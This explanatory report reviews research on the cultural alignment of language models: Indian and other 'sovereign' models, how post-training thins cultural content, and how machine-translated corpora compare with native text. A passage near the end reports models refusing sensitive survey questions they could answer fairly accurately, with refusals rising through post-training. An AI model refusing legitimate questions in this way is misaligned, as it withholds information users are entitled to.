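The most detailed evidence on values comes from India. Agarwal and colleagues tested six models built for Indian users and six general-purpose ones, including Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They compared the models' opinions with surveys of Indians and Americans, tested the models' knowledge of customs and etiquette, and had Indians write short texts with help from two of the models. On the whole, the Indian models were no closer to Indian culture than the general-purpose ones.

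### Six Indian models

India falls in the quarter of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map that combines traditional values with an emphasis on security. No model did. When the prompt named no country, all six Indian models were further from India's position on the map than the United States is.

A model can also be far from India because its answers are extreme or erratic, or because of how the prompt was worded, so distance alone doesn't show that its values are American. Under other prompts, Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, was closer to India than the United States is. Mistral 3.1, the French model that Sarvam-M is based on, was even closer.

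The 94 opinion questions that divide Indians and Americans show more clearly which way the models lean. All the general-purpose models tested leaned towards American opinion, though Agarwal and colleagues had to leave out GPT-4o because the method needs a model's internal probabilities. Three of the Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, leaned the same way, and the other three were close to neutral. Sarvam-M's lean was 22% of the maximum possible, which was larger than Mistral's.

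One of the questions is whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30% said it would be very good and 17% very bad, compared with 4% and 63% of Americans. Sarvam-M put 98% of its probability on "very bad", the most common American answer, but a much larger share than the percentage of Americans who chose it.

### What the regional training changed

Agarwal and colleagues attribute these results to a shortage of culturally grounded text, especially in pretraining, and call for corpora that communities write themselves. They offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and none of their experiments varies the training text. If correct, it would be a strong argument for community sourcing.

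At least five of the six Indian models were built on foreign ones: Gajendra and Airavata on Llama 2, Nanda on Llama 3, Aryabhatta on Google's Gemma, and Sarvam-M on Mistral 3.1. For Gajendra, Airavata and Nanda, the developers machine-translated English instruction data into Hindi or other Indian languages and added few examples originally written in Hindi. Only Krutrim-2 seems to have been pretrained entirely in India. It also leans American, but that result is hard to interpret without knowing what text the company used. So the study mostly tests the adaptation of finished foreign models and doesn't test pretraining on curated native text.

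For four of the models, Agarwal and colleagues also tested the model each was built from. The table shows each score before and after the Indian training. The knowledge scores are for CulturalBench's questions about India.

| Models | Knowledge of Indian customs | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 |
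| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 |
| Gemma → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 |
| Mistral 3.1 → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 |

The knowledge scores fell in three of four cases, but with only 46 questions, Sarvam-M's loss amounts to about one question and Gajendra's to five or six. The comparison may also be a little unfair to the Indian models. Their developers often began with a version without instruction tuning, but Agarwal and colleagues compared the result with the version that Meta, Google or Mistral had tuned. A small team's weaker instruction tuning could therefore look like lost knowledge.

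The opinion scores are more surprising, because all four Indian models were closer to Indian opinion than the models they came from were. The headline result doesn't show this because similarity to American opinion rose as well. Both similarities probably rose because the Indian models spread their probability more evenly over the options. Gajendra and Airavata, two of the neutral models, also scored near chance on etiquette questions, so their neutrality may be little more than guessing.

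Sarvam-M did far worse than Mistral on etiquette. When the prompt gave only the country, it scored 35% on 29 Indian stories, compared with Mistral's 61%. In one story, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians consider rude. Sarvam-M labeled this acceptable, while Mistral did not. But Sarvam-M also did worse when the prompt stated the rule (64%, compared with 78%), so part of its difficulty was in applying rules, which takes no knowledge of India.

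### Writing with a model's help

For the writing study, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 115 Indians online. Each wrote about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and drafted an email asking their boss for a holiday. Twenty-four wrote without AI suggestions, and the rest could accept or reject suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

For foods and public figures, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. It suggested pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey, much as GPT-4o did. Not all of these non-Indian suggestions were Western, as they included Malala Yousafzai, who is Pakistani. For festivals, Sarvam-M usually suggested Diwali, while GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on their Independence Day.

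Texts written with Sarvam-M were slightly more similar to those by people who wrote alone, at 0.575 compared with 0.559 for GPT-4o. Another group used Sarvam-M with a prompt identifying the user as Indian. Its first suggestions were then always Indian, but they still read like a travel brochure, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story". Sarvam-M evidently had information about Indian food but didn't use it unless prompted. OLMo-7B did much the same with the foods it had memorised.

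### Home-grown models in other countries

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models in six languages. Many of the questions came from citizenship tests, school exams and civil-service exams. Outside the United States, GPT-4o beat the best home-grown model everywhere except China.

| Language of the questions | Best home-grown model | Its score | GPT-4o |
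| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2% | 98.1% |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7% | 87.6% |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8% | 72.7% |

The Thai and Nordic models are small, so a fairer comparison is Llama 3 8B, the model they were built from. Llama scored 47.1% in Thai and 62.4% in Norwegian, so the regional training made no visible difference. HyperClovaX, which was trained mainly on Korean, is better evidence that local text makes a difference. It beat the large French and Chinese models by more than 14 points in Korean.

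Fifteen native speakers also rated the models' answers to everyday questions from 1 to 5, partly on how well they fitted local norms. GPT-4o scored 4.8 in Korean, compared with 4.3 for HyperClovaX, and 5.0 in Norwegian, compared with 1.8 for the Nordic model. The raters found the Nordic model's Norwegian almost unreadable (1.3 for fluency), which probably lowered its score for norms. When the models had to continue a well-known Korean novel, HyperClovaX scored 4.7 and GPT-4o 4.3. With only two or three raters per language, gaps of half a point mean little. The ratings also measure manners and local knowledge more than opinions.

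In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) tested whether a model that is good enough at a language also expresses the values of its speakers, using Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic, and compared the share in favour with World Values Survey results. The prompt named no country, so its language was the only clue to whose opinions to imagine.

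Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills matched local values better in all four languages. Among OpenAI's models, this held clearly only in English, and in Dutch the more skilled models matched local values worse. These trends are uncertain because each family had only three models. The models' tendency to lean towards American values didn't follow an obvious pattern either. Five of the six models were closer to American values than to local ones in Dutch, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese.

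A model's consistency predicted its match with local values better than its language skills did. This is partly because inconsistency limits how closely a model's answers can match a survey. If c is the correlation between a model's answers on two occasions, a single set of answers can correlate with a survey at no more than roughly √c, even if the model's average views match the population's exactly. With c = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.5. The best match Rystrøm and colleagues observed was about 0.4, and all the models were less consistent than the survey data. Some models may have no stable values that better language skills could bring closer to the population's.

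### Does the origin of the text matter?

An older comparison does suggest that local text can shift a model's answers. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) gave models descriptions of survey respondents and had them answer 30 World Values Survey questions as each person would. They used 303 descriptions each for Egypt and the United States, and matched the two sets on sex, age, class, education and marital status.

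AceGPT is a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained further on Arabic and English text. When asked in Arabic, Llama 2 matched Egyptians' actual answers 23.3% of the time and AceGPT 30.6%. When asked in English, Llama 2 matched Americans' answers 37.4% of the time and AceGPT 29.9%. Averaged over both languages, AceGPT was the only one of the four models tested that matched Egyptians more often than Americans, though it still matched Americans better when near misses received partial credit.

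This is the most encouraging result for local text, but AceGPT-Chat was also trained on Arabic instruction data, which may have changed its answers as much as its other Arabic text did. The test also measures how well a model plays a described person, not the opinions it gives by default.

Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues report in *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) that the developers of DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model from 2024, filtered out training text that reflected views specific to the United States, and that the model did worse on tests of alignment with American values. This suggests that models pick up values from their training text and that curators can weaken those values by filtering it. It doesn't show that the model took on any other country's values. To measure the filter's effect properly, someone would have to train a second copy of the model on the unfiltered text. Removing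 contested material also reduces cultural coverage, because the arguments within a society are part of its culture.

If a model's country of origin mattered a great deal, Chinese and American models should differ in predictable ways. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru et al., 2026) compared two models from each country. The researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements from the debating website Kialo, then scored the answers on six dimensions that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures, such as acceptance of unequal power. The American models agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, for example, and the Chinese ones disagreed. On the statements that divided the two pairs, the differences broadly resembled those between Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

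The scores of the individual models are much weaker evidence for this. When each model answered in its home language, Meta's Llama 3 was closer to China's DeepSeek-R1 than to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on five of the six dimensions. On indulgence, which ran from −2 to 2, Llama scored 0.02, DeepSeek 0.11, GPT-4.1 −0.34 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 −0.70. Two models per country are too few to say much about either country. The same four models also labelled the cultural content of each statement, although people checked a sample of the labels.

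Negru and colleagues doubt that developers deliberately skew something as large as a web corpus towards their own values, and consider instruction tuning a likelier cause of the differences. They did not test either explanation. A corpus could also reflect one country's values unintentionally, because of which pages were easiest to collect.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found even less sign of a Chinese outlook. They compared models with survey answers from 66 countries on 144 questions, using a score where 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States and Chile particularly well and Egypt and Myanmar poorly. GPT-5 was slightly closer to Chinese opinion than DeepSeek-R1 was, both in English (0.835 versus 0.817) and in Chinese (0.860 versus 0.850).

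Some failures that look like Western bias don't come from a lack of local text. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) had models pick out names, such as those of places, dishes and people, from passages in Arabic and English. In Arabic, Llama 3.3 recognised 95.6% of Western places but only 80.7% of Arab ones, though it recognised almost all of both in English.

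Many Arab places and dishes have names that are also ordinary Arabic words. The dish makloube shares its name with the word for "flipped", while "lasagna" means only one thing in Arabic. Naous and Xu found that models had trouble both with names that appeared fewer than ten times in a large Arabic web corpus and with names that appeared more than a million times. More Arabic text should help with the rare names but may do little for the common ones, because most of it would use those words in their ordinary sense. The study tested names, not values, but its result is a good reason to look for other causes before blaming the corpus.

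### Why values may change less than knowledge

A model can learn facts about one culture without forgetting facts about another. It can learn who won a pelota championship and still know who won the Super Bowl. But when someone asks, without naming a country, whether drinking alcohol is acceptable, the model has to give one answer, and every culture in its training text influences that answer.

Suppose 95% of the text about some issue comes from a society where 20% of writers approve, and 5% from one where 80% do. A model that mirrored the mixture would approve with probability

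0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.23.

Doubling the second society's share to 10% raises this only to 0.26, but it would give the model twice as many chances to learn about that society's festivals and food. Real models' answers also depend on the language of the question, so they aren't a simple average of the training data. But if the question is in English, a corpus in Hindi or Yoruba would have to be very large, or have a high sampling weight, to change the default answer much.

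People also seldom write down the norms they share. Thai journalists have no reason to tell their readers which parts of the body Thais consider high or low, but writers of English guidebooks do. Columnists write about divorce or religion because their readers disagree about them, so text about values probably contains a lot of argument and little of what everyone takes for granted. This is a plausible guess that none of these experiments tests.

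The people who write are also unrepresentative of the population. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that models' answers, averaged over their four models and both countries, matched middle-class and educated respondents better than poorer and less educated ones. A model that learned perfectly from Egyptian text would reflect the opinions of Egyptians who write. Community sourcing would correct this only if it reached people who rarely publish.

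Finally, after pretraining, developers train assistants towards one set of default behaviour for everyone. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares the judgements that four American models and DeepSeek make in different languages about scenarios involving institutions. Their Mandarin answers were pulled towards a Western moral baseline, which the study attributes to this later training. DeepSeek also judged more strictly in Mandarin than the American models did, which the study interprets as content moderation. If these explanations are right, a developer could undo much of what a corpus taught a model about values, whoever chose the texts.

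### Should a model agree with the majority?

Researchers who compare models' answers with survey responses usually treat a closer match as better, but a developer could reasonably disagree. In the survey that Agarwal and colleagues used, 53% of Indian respondents said that military rule would be a very or somewhat good way to govern, and it is far from obvious that an assistant for Indians should express the same view.

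One argument for matching a model's defaults to its users is that they should have a say in them. A model can't avoid having defaults, and if they don't come from its users, they come from a company's staff and whatever text was easiest to collect, neither of which Indians chose. Defaults also affect what people do, since a writing assistant that keeps suggesting pizza and barbecues may gradually change how Indians write about their own lives. Agarwal and colleagues argue that neutrality between India and America may suit a global model but is a failure in one marketed as Indian.

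However, a majority can be wrong, and it can be hostile to other people who use the model. National averages hide these people's views. Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that popular models broadly matched public opinion in Asia on general social issues but misrepresented religious views, especially those of minorities, and often amplified negative stereotypes. A developer who looked only at the overall match could miss these problems, and one who trained a model to agree with the majority on religion might make them worse. Answering a survey also differs from giving advice. Someone who asks an assistant about divorce probably wants help with a marriage, and the average national opinion of divorce is not much use for that.

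Liu and colleagues suggest average human opinion as the ideal target, since no model can match every country at once. That average would depend heavily on the weighting. Counting every person equally would give India and China about a third of the total weight, while counting every country equally would give Iceland as much weight as India. With either method, the model's answers would match few individuals' views.

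Agarwal and colleagues list three alternatives from earlier work on pluralism. On military rule, a model could set out the range of Indians' views, take whichever view the user asked it to represent, or favour military rule in about half its answers, in proportion to Indian opinion. The last option suits a simulated survey but would be odd in an assistant, because each user would get one opinion at random. *The Alignment Veto* (2025), which compares models with opinion surveys, including Arab ones, takes no position on whether models should match the surveys and calls for communities to discuss the question.

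Models should probably treat manners and politics differently. If a guest in India asks how to pass the salt, the model should answer according to local custom, which harms no one. On military rule or minority rights, it seems better to describe what people think and why. Surveys are then useful for detecting whether a model has absorbed one society's outlook, but not as a training target. A corpus of local newspapers, sermons and letters could help a model explain these disagreements accurately even if its default opinions didn't change.

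## What happens to cultural content after pretraining?

Local newspapers and sermons in a corpus help users only if the model still uses what it learned from them after post-training. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues describe cultural content as getting scarcer towards the end of training.

To measure this, Cohere researchers used their company's language model, Command A, to tag 5.6 million samples from ten public datasets. The model labelled each sample by subject, place and whether it was cultural, using the four senses of culture from AlKhamissi and colleagues plus a looser category called "general culture". A request to write a formal email to a boss in Korea or add up the cost of a wedding in India counts as cultural, but "Tell me about Mount Everest" doesn't.

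| Dataset | Use | Samples tagged | Cultural share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 860,000 | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Instruction tuning | 1,510,000 | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preference training | 62,000 | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning training | 110,000 | 0.8% |
| Aya Dataset | Instruction tuning | 134,000 | 68.0% |
| PRISM | Preference training | 8,000 | 50.3% |
| ShareLM | Record of people's conversations with AI | 2,910,000 | 23.9% |

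The share of cultural content falls from 65% in CulturaX to 12% in Dolci, and much of this drop after pretraining comes from the choice of subjects. Mathematics makes up 42% of Dolci samples and 89% of OpenThoughts samples, but less than 0.1% of CulturaX samples. If Dolci kept its own mix of subjects but each subject were as cultural as it is in CulturaX, about 35% of Dolci would be cultural. The change of subjects therefore accounts for the fall from 65% to 35%, and lower cultural shares within each subject account for the rest. In the humanities and arts, for example, 88% of CulturaX documents are cultural, compared with 49% of Dolci prompts.

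Some of the drop within subjects may come from the method. The model tagged whole web documents but only the prompts in post-training data, and a long page is more likely to mention a festival or a currency than a one-line question. Sahu and colleagues assume that a cultural prompt will get a cultural answer. But a prompt with no cultural content can also get a cultural answer, as when a model suggests pasta to someone who asks for a dinner idea.

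ShareLM, a collection of people's conversations with AI, is a fairer comparison for Dolci because the model tagged only the users' text in both. ShareLM's conversations were about twice as likely to be cultural as Dolci's prompts. Dolci's true cultural share is probably even lower than 12%, since Sahu and colleagues left out its code and tool-use examples. Instruction data does seem to have a smaller share of cultural content than people's conversations with AI.

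### Problems with the funnel

The cultural share doesn't fall at every stage. Sahu and colleagues report a share of 12.1% in instruction data and 17.9% in preference data, although they write that preference data contains even less culture. Preference prompts are less cultural in most subjects, but only 4% of them are about mathematics, which raises the overall share.

The four datasets at the top of the table also come from different teams and don't make up one model's training history. The 65% comes from a sample of 100,000 English documents and 10,000 for each other language. Small languages count for far more in that sample than in CulturaX, so the figure isn't the cultural share of the whole corpus.

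The tags are uncertain, since even people often disagreed about the cultural category (their agreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.57). Command A's agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.11 for traditional Chinese to 0.61 for Hindi. These figures are for choosing among seven labels, whereas the funnel requires only a choice between cultural and not cultural, which is probably easier. But all the human-checked prompts came from the Aya Dataset, so the check doesn't measure how well the tagging works on web pages.

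The definition of "cultural" is also broad. Command A tagged 95% of translation requests as cultural, and these requests make up more than a quarter of the cultural samples in the instruction, preference, reasoning and conversation data. A model may learn very little about Korea from translating a Russian passage into Korean.

These flaws don't overturn the main contrast. Tagging errors alone couldn't explain a gap between 65% and 0.8%, and nobody would expect a set of mathematics problems to contain much culture. The argument is weaker when it infers a loss of cultural knowledge from the low share of cultural content, because training on a million mathematics problems doesn't necessarily make a model forget what it learned about weddings.

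The Aya Dataset, which volunteers wrote, has the highest share of cultural prompts in the table. This suggests that volunteers who are asked for local topics write a higher share of cultural prompts than the usual instruction datasets contain, though Dolci has about twice as many in total because it is so much larger. CulturaX, an automatically filtered web crawl, has nearly as high a share as Aya, so the tags give no evidence that community curation makes *pretraining* text more cultural. Testing that would require tagging a crawl and a community-chosen corpus in the same languages, such as the two parts of ROOTS.

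### More languages, more places

As Sahu and colleagues added languages to each dataset one at a time, starting with the largest, the overall share of cultural content soon stopped rising, but the number of places kept growing. Adding Amharic to a corpus may not raise its cultural share, but it will add content about Ethiopia. Translation alone doesn't have this effect, because a mathematics problem about an American shop keeps that setting when translated into Amharic.

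Within a language, a few countries dominate. The table shows the leading places among the cultural CulturaX samples that had a place tag.

| Language | Leading places |
| --- | --- |
| Portuguese | Brazil 74%, Portugal 11%, United States 1% |
| German | Germany 63%, Austria 9%, Switzerland 6% |
| Spanish | Spain 32%, Mexico 13%, Argentina 13% |
| Arabic | Egypt 19%, Saudi Arabia 11%, Morocco 6% |
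| English | United States 18%, India 8%, United Kingdom 4% |

Brazil's 74% share for Portuguese is about right, since it has roughly three-quarters of the people in Portuguese-speaking countries. Angola and Mozambique, however, are underrepresented. They have some 70 million people between them, but neither is in the top five for Portuguese, where the fifth country has only 0.7%. Spain has more than twice as many samples as Mexico, with well under half the population.

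India is the most common place overall in both CulturaX and Dolci. For CulturaX, this may partly reflect the sampling, because India has many languages and each contributed up to 10,000 documents. The top 50 places in CulturaX include only one African country and one South American country.

### Putting culture back

Developers could try to add cultural content to post-training data that lacks it. Sahu and colleagues tried two methods on Tiny Aya, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters. For the training data, they translated 50,000 English prompts from Dolci into 66 other languages.

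The first experiment further trained an instruction-tuned version of Tiny Aya on only the cultural 15% of this data. The second started from the pretrained model and used all the data, but added markers between the prompt and the answer. These are short labels giving each example's culture category, subject, task, place and language. Half the training prompts had no markers, so that the model would learn to produce them itself. The table shows scores before and after the cultural training, and without and with markers.

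| Test | Cultural subset | Markers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NormAd (etiquette) | 70.8 → 71.0 | 65.4 → 73.4 |
| BLEnD (everyday facts) | 32.8 → 32.0 | 30.0 → 29.0 |
| BBQ (stereotypes) | 67.0 → 67.0 | 41.3 → 47.3 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 60.1 → 55.1 | 55.1 → 55.1 |
| Global MMLU (academic subjects) | 53.5 → 51.9 | 44.9 → 47.2 |

Training on the cultural subset barely changed the cultural scores and lowered the mathematics score by five points. The examples were translated from whatever cultural material an English dataset already contained, so this doesn't test native text. The method worked better for questions in English, where the NormAd score rose by 3.4 points.

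Markers look much more successful, with gains of 8 points on NormAd and 6 on BBQ, but the NormAd gain appeared only when the model answered directly. When it reasoned step by step first, markers lowered the score from 68.6 to 64.7. Perhaps writing out the labels works as a brief form of reasoning, which doesn't help when the model already reasons. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of the culture label, because the markers included four other kinds of label. Each result comes from a single run.

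Neither method improved scores on BLEnD, which tests everyday facts. This is the expected result if post-training mostly changes how a model uses its knowledge, in which case the facts have to come from pretraining.

Other attempts at cultural fine-tuning have had mixed results. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. They looked for features of the text, such as varied wording, that predict better cultural scores. The best predictor changed with the language, the model and the test, so a way of choosing data that works for Arabic may fail for Japanese.

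Fine-tuning can also improve a model's average match to a country while losing the variation within it. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports that tuning on cultural instructions brought models closer to a population's answers but made the models' answers less diverse. For the groups of Nigerians that Qwen2.5-7B served worst, tuning lowered its score from 51.5 to between 37 and 40.

### Whose views and dialects does post-training favour?

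The share of cultural content in a dataset does not show which culture its answers favour. In an early test, *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) compared models based on Llama 2 and Mistral before and after post-training. In one task, the model had to guess a secret word from a conversation in which one person gave hints about it. The speakers were American, Indian or Nigerian, and all used English.

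The pretrained models did about equally badly with Americans, Nigerians and Indians, guessing 5–8% of the words correctly. Instruction tuning raised scores for all three groups, but it also widened the gap between dialects from about 1 point to as much as 17 across the models. One Mistral model's score rose by 29 points for Americans, 20 for Nigerians and 15 for Indians. Preference training had a much smaller effect.

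The models' answers to survey questions also moved towards American opinion after post-training. Llama 2's answers were 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion than to American opinion before post-training, and 3.5 points closer to American opinion afterwards. The models' answers also moved towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan and China, but not relative to opinion in Germany, Brazil or Australia. These models are old, and the shifts are only a few points.

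Ryan and colleagues also found a limit to what preference training changes. The reward model they studied, which scores answers during preference training, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 poll (a correlation of 0.93). Yet the language model trained with it kept nearly the same ranking as its pretrained version. Views from pretraining may remain where the preference data doesn't cover a topic, which is encouraging for anyone building a corpus.

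Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through post-training and asked them 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion. Instruction tuning set the models' positions early, and those positions depended heavily on the dataset. On immigration, a small Llama model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer after training on WildChat, a set of real conversations with GPT-3.5. Training on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, instead made it 15 points more likely to support immigration.

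Preference training on UltraFeedback usually changed the positions less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly express the same values. When they built answer pairs that differed in values, preference training did change the model's views. This is a good reason not to rely on the funnel's percentages, because 18% of UltraFeedback's prompts can be cultural while the model learns nothing from the answers about which cultural view to prefer.

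A model can also exaggerate an imbalance in its data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three models on survey questions that divide pairs of American groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. They varied the proportion p of training answers that matched the first group's majority, then measured

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model sided with each group. A model that copied the mixture would have an agreement of p. Instead, on questions that the training covered, agreement was further from one half than p was. With p = 0.7, for example, an agreement of 0.9 would mean that the model had turned a 70% majority into a 90% one. Liu and colleagues saw this with instruction tuning alone and with four sequences that added preference or reinforcement training, though reasoning before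 answering mostly prevented it.

Further instruction tuning on a balanced mixture removed a model's lean, but a common form of preference training left most of it in place. The groups were all American, so applying this result to countries is a guess. If it does apply, a country that supplies most of the opinions in the instruction data could account for an even larger share of the model's answers.

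The evidence on dialects is less consistent. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes a bias in reward models against African American Language. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that every reward model it tested scored standard American English higher on some topics and the African American variety higher on others. Averaged over topics, one Llama-based reward model scored the standard variety higher, but this reversed after instruction tuning. Developers can't rely on reward model scores to correct a gap left by pretraining.

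When a cultural norm conflicts with what an individual wants, the direction of change also depends on the model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning made Llama more likely to put the individual's preference first, and Mistral and DeepSeek more likely to follow the norm. Post-training clearly changes how models handle culture, but it doesn't simply make them more Western.

### Is the knowledge lost or hidden?

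A model that stops giving a correct answer after post-training may have lost the knowledge, or may still have it but not use it. The difference matters to corpus builders because adding more text does little to help in the second case.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 models before and after further training. They counted the questions that a model first got right and then got wrong, and subtracted the number expected from lucky guesses:

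forgetting = F − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1).

F is the share of answers that went from right to wrong, a₁ and a₂ are the accuracies before and after, and k is the number of options. Suppose accuracy on yes-or-no questions falls from 80% to 70%, and 16% of answers go from right to wrong. Guessing accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, which leaves 10% as forgetting.

Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with a peak in a category called "Culture". This gives the funnel at most indirect support, because the category contains only two tasks, one on whether statements about sport are plausible and one on recommending films, and nothing on customs, food or etiquette. Harmon and colleagues also warn that their measure can't separate lost knowledge from knowledge that the prompt failed to bring out. Some models, for instance, got worse at giving answers in the required format.

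There is better evidence that models often have cultural knowledge they don't show. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, and it answered orange. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 37 points higher on questions in English that named the user's country than on the same questions in the local language with no country named. The gap was 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter version. Weaker skills in the local language probably explain part of the gap.

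Such gaps can arise without post-training. OLMo-7B, which had no post-training, rarely mentioned the foods it had memorised.

Refusals are a clearer case of post-training hiding cultural content. *The Alignment Veto* tested 26 models on survey questions from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, including 29 on sensitive topics such as homosexuality and domestic violence. When a model refused to answer, the researchers measured the probabilities it gave to the possible answers at that point. These hidden answers scored 0.718 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the national average, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave.

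That gap is small, and the refused questions may simply have been easier to get right. The results for the OLMo 3 family are more persuasive. The 32-billion-parameter model refused 9% of sensitive questions after instruction tuning, 19% after preference training and 36% after reinforcement learning. Its accuracy when it did answer rose from 0.60 to 0.67 and stayed there. If training had been erasing the model's knowledge, accuracy should have fallen.

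Of the 29 questions, models tended to refuse 11 that they could answer fairly accurately, and they readily gave inaccurate answers to 9, mostly about gender equality. *The Alignment Veto* predicts that those 9 answers would improve only with training on text from the region. More local text would do little for the 11 they tended to refuse unless developers also changed what the model refuses to discuss.

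These findings concern opinions on a few sensitive topics, and Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much cultural knowledge from pretraining is lost later. Researchers could measure this by testing the same model on BLEnD or BertaQA after each stage of training, with and without the country named in the prompt. If the score fell only when the country wasn't named, the model would still have the knowledge.

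## Can translated text, synthetic text or prompting do the job instead?

If a model already has the relevant knowledge, a better prompt may be enough to bring it out. If it doesn't, developers can machine-translate or generate billions of tokens in a language without involving its speakers. Curation looks slow and small-scale by comparison. The curated ROOTS corpus has about 341 billion tokens. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus of about 4.8 trillion tokens in 36 languages, all machine-translated from English. That corpus includes 178 billion tokens of Maltese, compared with 1 billion in HPLT 3.0.

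Volume alone doesn't settle the matter, though. To replace curation, a method has to give the model cultural content that it lacked.

### Translated web pages

Idahl and colleagues translated 155 million high-quality English web documents into each of several languages. They then trained models with about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either this translated text or native text from HPLT 2.0. On general benchmarks in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text matched the native-text models' final score after 28 billion tokens and finished about 15% higher.

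Many of those benchmarks are translations from English, which probably favours translated training text. The English pages had also passed a stricter quality filter than the native-language pages, and Idahl and colleagues accept that this difference in quality may explain the whole gain.

On tests written in Norway, however, models trained on native text did better than models trained on translated text. They scored higher on Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster throughout training. They also had the higher average across all 33 Norwegian tasks, though the models trained on translated text did better on two tests adapted from English.

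*Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern. The team translated English educational web pages into nine languages and combined the translations with the English originals to make TransWebEdu, a 1.7-trillion-token corpus. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it, which matched Google's Gemma, a model twice its size, on general benchmarks averaged over the nine languages. They then continued training on a mixture that included about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

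| Test | Translated text only | After adding web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General benchmarks in Indonesian | 47.5 | 49.8 |
| Everyday reasoning written by Indonesians (COPAL-ID) | 48.8 | 57.6 |
| General benchmarks in French | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 |

COPAL-ID has two options per question, and the model scored no better than chance until it was trained on real Indonesian text. Its score then rose by 10 points in standard Indonesian and 7 in Jakarta slang, so the model hadn't just learned slang. The second stage also included a little more translated text, but the model had already been trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of it, so the addition is unlikely to explain the gain.

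This is good evidence for using native text, but not for curating it. The web text was split evenly among ten languages, so only about 4.5 billion tokens were Indonesian. Those tokens were a random sample from mC4, the crawled dataset with the mislabelled Hawaiian. Where a crawl has plenty of native text, a developer may not need volunteers to get a similar gain.

### Why translation keeps the topics of the English web

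A translated web page keeps the original's names, places and assumptions about the reader, like the mathematics problem about an American shop. English idioms usually become literal phrases or disappear. In MultiSynt/MT, the Maltese, Basque and Georgian sections come from the same English sample, so adding a language introduces almost no new subjects. English pages also describe other cultures, but a multilingual model has probably already been trained on many of them in English.

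For *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write questions from local sources in 11 languages, then looked for English pages that directly supported the answers. They found such pages for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions (4.7%). The share is low partly because the writers deliberately looked for facts outside the usual English sources, but translating English pages can't supply facts those pages don't contain. Translating from local languages into English would help more. Idahl and colleagues mention FineTranslations, a dataset that does this for more than 500 languages, but this approach requires local text to translate.

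Translated text is still useful for teaching a model to read and write a language. According to *The Masked Advantage* (2026), poor answers to cultural questions in a local language often come from weak language skills rather than missing knowledge, so translated text could also improve those answers.

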